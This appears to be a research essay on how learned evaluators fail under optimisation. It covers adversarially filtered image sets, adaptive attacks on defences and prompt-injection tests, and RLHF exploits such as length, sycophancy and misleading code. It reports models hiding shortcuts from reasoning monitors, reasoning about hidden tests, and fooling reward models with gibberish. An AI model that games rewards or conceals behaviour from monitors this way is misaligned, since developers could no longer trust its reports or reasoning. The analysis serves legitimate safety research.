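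A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, also got only 2.17% right, so very few of the errors came from chance differences between training runs. If a second evaluator is used to check the first one's choices and the two are similar, the second will often make the same mistake.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), by a co-author of the original paper, counts errors as transferring when an unseen model does about as badly as the model used for filtering. By that standard, the errors transferred well to older and similar networks but only partly to better ones. AlexNet, from 2012, had 1.8% accuracy, the larger ResNet-152 had 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer with a quite different design, had 28.2%.

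In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern across 204 models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photos were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among models much more accurate than ResNet-50, each further percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photos came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models that exist at the time. They give a similar example from language, a filtered test of common sense called Swag. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

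Weaker models don't always share a stronger model's errors either. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a filtered language test on which the weaker GPT-1 did not reliably repeat BERT's mistakes.

### What the networks got wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate photos and describe several kinds of mistake, though they don't say how common each one is:

- **Stretching a concept too far.** Networks took metal for a sundial and thin radiating lines for a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders.
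- **Relying on color and texture.** Some of the dragonfly mistakes seem to be of this kind.
- **Relying on the background.** Networks associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.
- **Changing the answer erratically.** In different photos of a swimming alligator, networks saw a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Nguyen and colleagues' evolved "starfish" exploited a similar reliance on color, so a deliberate filter and a blind search for high confidence can reveal the same weakness.

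Framing also plays a part. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *ImageNet-Hard* that enlarging each ImageNet-A photo and cropping it to the center raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. With 36 different crops of each photo, the network labeled at least one correctly for 56% of the photos, while random guessing would manage 18%. In many of these photos, then, the network could recognize the object but did not pick it out from its surroundings. (The 56% isn't an accuracy that anyone could get in practice, since choosing the right crop requires knowing the answer.)

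The mistakes were hard to correct with more training. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still labeled less than 2% of the remaining photos correctly. By contrast, one round of retraining on evolved images had greatly lowered an ImageNet classifier's confidence in new ones. The natural errors may be too varied for retraining to correct. If no label could appear more than 15 times, the shortlist of 1,452 dragonflies included at least 97 different wrong labels.

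Adversarial training didn't help either, and lowered accuracy slightly, to 1.68%. On another set of unaltered photos, Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's resistance to small attacks and its accuracy on those photos, after allowing for its ordinary accuracy (r = −0.05). A developer who has made an evaluator hard to attack with tiny changes shouldn't expect it to make fewer mistakes on real inputs.

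### Current models and the next filter

These accuracy figures are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% on ImageNet-A for its largest model, which learned from 5.4 billion captioned images and classifies a photo by matching it to the names of the classes. In a comparison in *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), five much smaller models of this kind scored between 80% and 90%, close to the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people.

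Taesiri and colleagues ran a similar filter with a newer model, CLIP, which was released in 2021 and gets 71% on ImageNet-A. They searched several image collections and kept the 13,925 pictures for which CLIP mislabeled all 324 zoomed versions. They then removed 295 that were plainly unusable, 2,280 that failed a check of the labels, and 370 from classes that overlap, such as "tub" and "bathtub". They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 still have wrong labels. About a third of CLIP's apparent errors therefore seem to have been problems with the labels or the pictures.

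This is a general weakness of filtering by mistakes, because the filter keeps every case where the evaluator disagrees with the label, including those where the label is wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong and the classifier makes mistakes on 10% of photos, about one disagreement in eleven comes from a wrong label. If the classifier makes mistakes on only 1% of photos, about half of the disagreements do. The disagreements therefore need more careful checking as the evaluator improves.

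### ImageNet-O: high confidence in the wrong thing

Hendrycks and colleagues built a second set, ImageNet-O, from pictures that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took a larger collection with about 22,000 classes, removed the original 1,000, and kept pictures that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those 1,000 with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus*, which looks a bit like ImageNet's triceratops. The paper doesn't give the confidence threshold or the number of candidates filtered.

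A classifier should be less confident about these pictures than about ordinary ones, so the researchers tested whether low confidence could identify them. Their measure (the area under the precision-recall curve) is 100% if every ImageNet-O picture gets less confidence than every ordinary one, and about 17% if confidence is unrelated to which kind of picture it is. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1% and DeiT-base 24.8%, so these errors also transferred to both models.

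Scores for current models would be hard to compare with these. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a model trained on the larger collection, and many newer models have trained on billions of varied pictures. Still, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark.

Labels can be wrong here too. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that most test sets then in use for this task had severe problems, and that in some, more than half the pictures contained an object from one of the supposedly absent classes. Choosing pictures by high confidence makes this error more likely, because a picture that a classifier confidently labels "banana" may in fact contain a banana.

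ImageNet-O is closer than ImageNet-A to what a selector would find. Suppose a selector searches for the best picture of a triceratops in a collection that has none, using the classifier's confidence as the score. It will return whichever wrong picture scores highest, perhaps the *Tyrannosaurus*. The filter for ImageNet-O also selected pictures with high scores. It used the true labels only beforehand, to remove pictures that deserved high scores.

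As with the evolved images, though, an ImageNet-O picture doesn't have to outscore a real example. The test with ordinary pictures suggests that ImageNet-O pictures often get as much confidence as a typical real example, but the best real example might still score higher.

### An attacker's goal with a sampler's method

The filter behind ImageNet-A uses the true label to look for mistakes, as an attacker would. But it only samples images, as best-of-n does, and doesn't alter them. Basart compares the results to the work of an "adversarial photographer", a hypothetical attacker who can choose what to photograph and from where but can't edit the picture.

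ImageNet-A therefore shows that errors also occur on real photos, and that different networks share many of them. Someone who samples enough real photos and knows the right answers will find some of these errors.

A selector doesn't know the right answers, and most of ImageNet-A would be of little use to it. The filter networks gave every dragonfly in the set a "dragonfly" score of 15% or less, so a selector looking for the best dragonfly picture would rank these photos near the bottom. They are good options with a large negative error X, and at worst the selector overlooks them. A selector is misled when a bad option has a large positive error.

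If a network labels a photo of a fox in the snow "shovel", it has scored the photo too low for "fox" and too high for "shovel". The "shovel" score can still be low, because it only has to beat the photo's scores for other labels, which it might do with a confidence of 20%. A selector that picks the photo with the highest "shovel" score would choose the fox only if it outscored every photo of a real shovel.

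To test how often this happens, Hendrycks and colleagues could have ranked all the photos in their large labeled collection by their score for each class, then counted how many of the top ones showed something else. The paper reports no such ranking. The estimate of one error in 50 downloads is the rate at which a sampler finds a dragonfly photo that scores too low. Best-of-n fails when a photo of something else outscores all the real dragonflies, which could happen much less often.

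## Attackers that adapt to the defence

ImageNet-A is a fixed set of photos, so developers could keep improving their models until the models classified most of the photos correctly. An attacker, however, can look for new errors every time the classifier changes. A defence may therefore stop every attack in a fixed test by breaking only the search method that the test used, while leaving the evaluator's errors in place.

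Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete and uses knowledge of how the defence works. The only restrictions are those of the threat model, such as how far each pixel may change. They applied this standard to nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, without changing the images more than the original papers allowed.

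### Hidden gradients

If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, a white-box attacker who follows it gets lost even when an error is very close.

A defense called thermometer encoding replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slightly different color usually gives the same row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. This gradient is only roughly right, but following it for enough steps still leads to an error. In the designers' own test, which let each color value change by up to 0.031 (about 8 steps out of 256), the network stayed 50% accurate. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 1% at half that limit and 0% at the full limit.

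Another defense resizes each image by a random amount and adds random padding before the network classifies it, so a gradient computed for one size and position may be wrong for the next. The designers had tried an attack on a small set of sizes and positions, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and fooled the network every time. As in score-only search, averaging removed the noise but required more computation.

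PixelDefend first cleans each image by shifting it slightly toward one that a generative model rates as more probable. The cleaning is a long chain of computations, each of which multiplies the gradient by some factor. If each of 1,000 steps shrank the gradient by 10%, only about 10⁻⁴⁶ of it would remain. But the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, so Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing, which was accurate enough.

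| Defense | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches, and similar transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

(The rows aren't comparable with each other, because the data and the limits differ.)

Defense-GAN, the defense that partly survived, replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Some of the generator's own images fool the classifier, and a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and this error protected it from an attack using those images. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time.

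The other two defenses used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not show that either was weaker than its designers had reported. The better one kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 limit. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had seemed to raise accuracy under attack to 80%, but the adaptive attack cut this to 30%, so the combination was worse than adversarial training alone. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the network was never trained against strong ones.

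Testers can look for signs of hidden gradients. A white-box attacker can do anything a score-only attacker can, so if the score-only attack works better, something is wrong with the white-box attack. The same is true if random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed, or if a larger allowed change doesn't help the attacker. With no limit on the change, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. The thermometer network showed one of these signs when images made to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had only reduced it to 80%.

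Designers soon learned to run adaptive tests of their own, but these tests missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defenses from leading conferences, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers have to tailor the attack to each defense by hand. So although one successful attack proves that a defense can fail, a failed attack is hard to interpret, because the tester may not have thought of the right one.

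A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it covers every attack within its limit, including ones nobody has invented. Randomized smoothing gives such a guarantee for small changes, but loses some accuracy. Among defenses without a guarantee, adversarial training has lasted best. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up in tests, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of change it wasn't trained on.

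### Whoever moves second has the advantage

Gilmer and colleagues explain the pattern by whether the attacker or the defender acts first. An attack method that does not depend on the defender's model produces inputs from a fixed distribution. The defender can collect samples and train the model on them, or train a detector to recognize them. But if the attacker sees the finished model before choosing inputs, the inputs depend on that model. Retraining the model then changes the inputs, so the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

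Suppose there are two attacks and two defenses, and each defense stops only one of the attacks. Then whoever chooses second always wins. More generally, if s(a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defense d,

max over a of [min over d of s(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of s(a, d)].

When a defence is tested against a fixed set of attacks, the defender is roughly in the position of choosing second, because the designer can adjust the defence until it passes. Once the defence is deployed, the attacker usually chooses second and can adapt to it.

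Choosing a defence at random for each input and keeping the choice secret would limit each attack in this example to a 50% success rate. This helps less if some input gets past both defences, and attackers can look for such inputs by averaging gradients over random draws of the defence.

### Fixed and adaptive tests of language models

Tests of language models show the same gap. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studied instructions that an attacker plants in an email or calendar entry for a model to read. Attacks built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist them. The best attack built against Gemini 2.5 itself succeeded 53.6% of the time in one scenario and 94.6% in another. The two tests used different prompts, so these numbers don't measure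 the gap exactly, but Shi and colleagues say the 18% alone would have misled them.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard guard model let through 8% of a fixed set of attacks, but 40% and 98% of attacks by two adaptive methods. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several defenses for one small model in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The most successful fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, since they ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases picked for being vulnerable and the fixed ones on 420.

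Adaptive attacks don't always do much better than fixed ones. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a defence that held in 94% of fixed tests and 87% of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks can also do worse, as they did in 8 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence that Shi and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.0. They suspect that those defences gave the attacker's search poor feedback without removing the errors, much as hiding a gradient does. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and judge the defence by whichever succeeds more often.

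### Does ordinary training adapt?

Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce an adaptive attacker. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a language model learned to attack each defended model by trying attacks and getting rewards for the ones that worked. Against one target model, it succeeded 57.4% of the time when the target had one defence and 37.0% when it had another, although fixed tests had ranked the two defences in the opposite order. RLHF uses the same general kind of algorithm, but this model became an attacker because it was rewarded for successful attacks.

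An RLHF policy is a selector and does not aim to defeat its evaluator, but it has some of the same advantages as an adaptive attacker. The evaluator is usually frozen before the policy is trained against it, and training then adjusts the policy using scores on many thousands of answers.

But training responds only to what affects the reward. If a monitor's verdict lowers the reward, the policy gets feedback about the monitor and may learn to avoid it. If the monitor only reports to the developers, the policy gets no such feedback, though training could still happen to produce behavior that the monitor misses. This distinction matters for the alignment researcher Quintin Pope's claim that gradient descent does not adapt to an alignment technique, since some techniques are part of the reward and others aren't.

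Google accidentally tested this in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers read to see what a model is doing. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that excluded the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

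If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, which is only a guess, then silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled and openly mentioned ones fell by about 10%. Anyone judging by the words alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The rise in shortcuts may be unrelated to the penalty, since ordinary training can also cause it.

This can happen without the model having a goal of hiding anything. The model was already taking some shortcuts silently before the penalty had much effect, and training only had to make those more common. Natural selection works the same way when predators make a moth species better camouflaged without any moth trying to hide. The formula for the best policy with a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/τ). The number of open shortcuts for every silent one fell from about 7.9 at the start to about 1.7 at the end, a factor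 of about 4.5, or e^1.5. If two shortcuts are otherwise equally good, a penalty of 1.5τ for mentioning one is enough to produce this shift.

In Google's run, the penalty removed many of the words but not the shortcuts. So training did adapt to the penalty, in the sense that matters to a developer who relies on reading the reasoning. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), which tests privacy defenses, makes a similar point about adaptive attackers: "a defense may remove one feature without removing the underlying signal."

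A penalty that doesn't target shortcuts can also have this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that when training included a KL penalty, models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described really solving the problem. This is possibly because the penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model would write, which was mostly about solving problems.

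A policy may also have a goal concerning its evaluator. OpenAI has published excerpts of reasoning in which models consider what a monitor can see and whether hidden tests will check their work. In one, the model considers breaking an instruction not to use code, reasons that someone could notice, and decides to comply. A model that reasons like this could look for an evaluator's errors on purpose, even if the training algorithm is not designed to find them. The excerpts show that such reasoning occurs, but not how much it contributes to what models learn.

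Researchers are starting to measure these effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for calculating which training pressures make a given trait more common. For silent shortcuts, such a calculation could separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of rewarding successful solutions.

### Retraining the evaluator

Developers can update the evaluator by collecting the policy's latest outputs, having people label them, and training the evaluator on the labels. The evaluator then adapts after the policy, whose current version produces a fixed distribution of outputs. Gilmer and colleagues expect the defender to do well in this situation. But if the policy then trains against the updated evaluator, it is again the last to adapt.

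Even so, retraining may help more against a selector than against an attacker. Suppose an evaluator has three errors, which add 5, 3 and 1 points to the score of a worthless answer, while the best honest answer gains 2 points. A selector will exploit the first error until developers fix it, and then the second. Once both are fixed, it will give the honest answer, because that gains more than the third error would. An attacker would still exploit the third error. To get good behavior from a selector, developers only have to fix the errors that add more points than the best honest answer gains.

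This assumes that the evaluator has few large errors and that fixing one doesn't create another. That evidently wasn't true of the digit classifier that Nguyen and colleagues kept retraining on evolved images.

The new training data may also cover too little. He and colleagues point out that an attacker optimized only for high reward can keep repeating one successful trick, so thousands of examples may teach the defender about only that trick. An RLHF policy that has settled on one exploit would produce similarly narrow data. He and colleagues reward their simulated attacker for variety as well as success, and train the defended model on the results. Adaptive attacks then succeeded an average of 2.9% of the time on one model and 3.8% on another.

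Le and colleagues let the defense learn while it is in use. After each harmful failure that a judge model detects, their system writes a rule for recognizing similar cases and adds it to the defended model's instructions when a later request seems related. The two adaptive methods that beat the standard guard model 40% and 98% of the time beat this system 8% and 18% of the time. However, the system can learn only from failures that the judge detects.

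Retraining a reward model has the same limitation. If the people who label the new outputs make the same mistake as the evaluator, their labels will confirm it. In Google's run, someone who identified shortcuts only by reading the model's reasoning would have missed 11% of them at the start and 36% at the end. An evaluator trained on those labels would have learned to accept the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention.

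## Why RLHF finds fluent exploits and not gibberish

An attacker who can see a reward model's gradients tends to end up with a string of nonsense that the model scores too highly. RLHF also raises the reward model's score over many steps, yet it usually produces readable answers that are too long, too agreeable or too confident. Reward models don't reliably reject gibberish, and some score certain gibberish above GPT-5's answers. RLHF rarely finds such gibberish because the policy starts out writing fluent text, learns only from its own answers and is penalized for improbable ones.

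### Learning only from samples

A policy π has an average score of Σ π(x)U(x), summed over all possible answers x. Training changes π but not the evaluator's score U, so the slope of the average score with respect to the policy's parameters is

Σ U(x) ∇π(x) = Σ π(x) · U(x) ∇log π(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, so training can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging U(x)∇log π(x). Most algorithms also subtract a baseline from each score, such as the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Answers that score above the baseline then become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

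An answer that the policy never writes contributes nothing to this estimate. One nonsense string from an attack by Kwa and colleagues has a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chatbot, or about one chance in 10⁵⁸², so no training run will sample it. A particular fluent answer can also be very improbable (a log-probability of −100 is about one chance in 10⁴³), but nearly everything the chatbot writes is fluent, so training gets plenty of information about which fluent answers score well.

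In principle, a policy could still reach nonsense gradually, because each update changes what it samples next, but the steps along the way would also have to raise the score.

### No gradient through the evaluator

In the formula above, U(x) is just a number, so training never uses the slope of the score with respect to the text. A gradient attacker does use it. Kwa and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, against the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The method uses the slope to find promising token swaps and does not favor text that a person would write.

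A lack of gradients can't fully explain why RLHF finds fluent exploits and not gibberish, because score-only attacks on image classifiers also find errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* confirms this for reward models. In its experiment, a language model writes an answer, and a fixed scramble of the vocabulary turns it into gibberish by replacing each token with another. The reward model scores the gibberish, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model using only that score, with no KL penalty. The main target was a Skywork reward model that had ranked first on a standard test.

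| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled answers before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled answers after training | 43.78 | 100% |

Reinforcement learning can find high-scoring gibberish without gradients if it starts from gibberish. A second reward model was nearly as easy to fool, scoring 93% of the scrambled answers above GPT-5's.

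Ordinary RLHF doesn't end up at gibberish partly because most gibberish, like the random tokens, scores far below a fluent answer. A fluent policy that drifts toward it will usually lose reward. Producing only part of a successful string may not help either. In a variant of the experiment with a different scramble, the first 1,792 tokens of the trained answers scored only about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30.

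The experiment changed the starting text and left out the KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much each matters. The starting text does seem to matter a lot. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker specifically to find errors, but it didn't start from scrambled text, and its answers stayed readable. So RLHF's fluency doesn't depend on the policy being a selector.

### The price of improbable text

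The KL penalty charges the policy for writing text that the original model would rarely write. Let π₀ be the original model and β the strength of the penalty (the earlier formula called them π_ref and τ). The policy maximizes

Σ π(x)U(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

and its probabilities must add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) solves this by adding the term λ(Σ π(x) − 1), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(x) is zero:

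U(x) − β[log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) · e^(U(x)/β) · e^((λ − β)/β).

The last factor is the same for every answer and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore proportional to π₀(x)exp(U(x)/β), and it is unique because the objective is strictly concave.

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the factor e^(U(x)/β) as the evidence from the reward.

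For two answers *a* and *b*, the best policy prefers *a* only if

U(*a*) − U(*b*) > β[log π₀(*b*) − log π₀(*a*)].

Suppose a fluent answer has a log-probability of −100 and a nonsense string has one of −1,340. To overcome that gap, the string's reward must be higher than the answer's by more than 1,240β, or 124 at β = 0.1.

This compares only two strings, but there are many fluent answers and many nonsense strings. To compare whole types of answer, we use each type's total probability p under the original model. If every answer of one type scores D points more than every other answer, the penalized policy multiplies the odds of that type by e^(D/β). The type makes up half of the policy's output when D = β log((1 − p)/p). The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

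| Type of answer | Share under the original model | Advantage needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's mistake | 20% | 0.14 |
| Has an unusual quirk | 1% | 0.46 |
| Is high-scoring gibberish of any kind | One in a billion | 2.1 |
| Is one string with log-probability −1,340 | One in 10⁵⁸² | 134 |

A flaw that is already common in the original model's answers can take over during training even if the evaluator overrates it only very slightly. Gibberish needs a larger error in its favor. How much larger depends on how often the original model writes high-scoring gibberish, and a few thousand sampled answers are too few to measure that rate. Even if the error is large enough, the model may never produce high-scoring gibberish during training.

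### What the attack on Starling would cost

Kwa and colleagues used their attack to measure what a policy would gain from nonsense. Their best string scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of −1,339.70 under Llama 2-chat. They consider a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chatbot. Its KL divergence from the chatbot is about

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

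The paper prints a minus sign before 1,339.70, but its result is right. It gives the gain in average reward as 0.02571. Its formula subtracts 0.3329 from the string's score, which would give a gain of 0.019. The printed gain is right only if the chatbot's average reward is −0.3329.

The nonsense string's gain of about 0.026 is very small for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and would exceed the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.002. By the usual formula, best-of-n sampling reaches the same divergence at about 1.7 million samples. If the chatbot's scores are roughly normal, the best of those samples would be about five standard deviations above average.

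This explains why a policy wouldn't use that string, but a better attack might find one it would use. Kwa and colleagues ran one method on one reward model and could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. They also argue that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works, because if the errors have heavy tails, a policy can exploit them with almost no increase in KL divergence.

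### Length

The simplest fluent exploit is to write more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three sets of preference data. On one of these sets, WebGPT, which contains questions with human-rated answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

They then grouped the answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, the reward should have risen for answers of the same length. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain came from such improvements. The share was 27% for a set of conversations and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

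They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may themselves favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time. So training for length also changed the answers in some other way that the judges liked.

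A longer answer can contain more information, so rewarding length isn't always a mistake, but the reward model seems to have learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were not preferred more often than shorter ones. The correlation between reward and length then almost disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

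Penalizing length can replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers but also made the policy express more confidence and get fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

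Lamparth and colleagues think the policy switched from one overrated feature to another. A selector would be expected to do this when developers fix only the largest of several errors. Shorter answers also leave less room for qualifications and reasoning, so the shortness itself may have caused some of the change.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the error, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer in the set. The difference may appear only in answers that a policy generates after training against the repaired reward model. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out that the error had moved.

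### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is also easy for a policy to find, because models already do it sometimes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favor it. They added a hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

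An ordinary model then answered freely, and best-of-n sampling picked the answer with the highest reward. Drawing more samples made the winning answer more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and more likely to correct it on the others. The evaluator's error therefore predicted whether selection would favor agreement or correction.

Under the formula for the best policy, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(U/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. This can happen even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. The average reward is then 1 for corrections and 0.03 for agreement. With β = 1, the average of e^(U/β) is 2.7 for corrections and 1.2 for agreement, so agreement becomes less common.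 With β = 0.25, the averages are 55 and about 1,600, so agreement becomes more common. A reward model could therefore appear to discourage sycophancy in a test with a strong penalty, but increase it when the penalty is weaker.

The bias toward agreeing with the user seems to come from the people who provide the preferences, and it can arise without strange text fooling them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and others of one of Anthropic's datasets, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person shares the prompt's mistaken belief.

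In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, the model called this incredibly powerful, according to Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds sycophancy and overconfidence in state-of-the-art reward models, along with a preference for certain models' writing styles.

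Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. But applying this penalty requires a program that detects even implied agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's errors too.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy can also learn to make a wrong answer harder to recognize. Besides the disputed reading-comprehension result, Wen and colleagues reported one from programming problems. They rewarded the policy when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. College students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the policy wrote before training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward.

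The trained model's wrong programs were less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The students relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading questions, the trained model defended wrong answers with consistent arguments and convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. People often found the original model's made-up evidence irrelevant or nonsensical.

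*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, which found that the reading stories had been cut short, also reports that training cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens. A policy may therefore have written dense programs just to fit the limit. However, in the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The original researchers reply there that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that real people don't have time to check long texts either.

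So the programming result is better evidence than the reading result, although nobody has repeated it with the problems fixed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was responsible.

In other experiments, RLHF also led to fluent exploits of a kind that the original models could already write. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to over 80%. On the paper's test of shopping advice, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), policies that exploited the reward model wrote needlessly cautious refusals and overlong answers about Christmas and cacti.

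### Weak penalties and long training

A very weak penalty does less to keep the policy fluent. Suppose two equally likely answers score 1.00 and 0.99. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives the first 52% of the time and the second 48%. With no penalty, it always gives the first. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The remaining answer could be fluent and correct, or gibberish if gibberish scores highest.

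Wen and colleagues list experiments where maximizing a reward made text less fluent and more repetitive, in tasks that include translation, summarization, storytelling, dialogue and computer code. Not all of these involved learned reward models. In one, the reward was ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and the model's summaries were barely readable.

Singhal and colleagues also ran their length-only training without the penalty. On the conversation data, removing it lengthened the answers from 98 tokens to 163 and lowered their win rate against the original model from 64% to 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty had ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. On the technical questions, removing the penalty made almost no difference.

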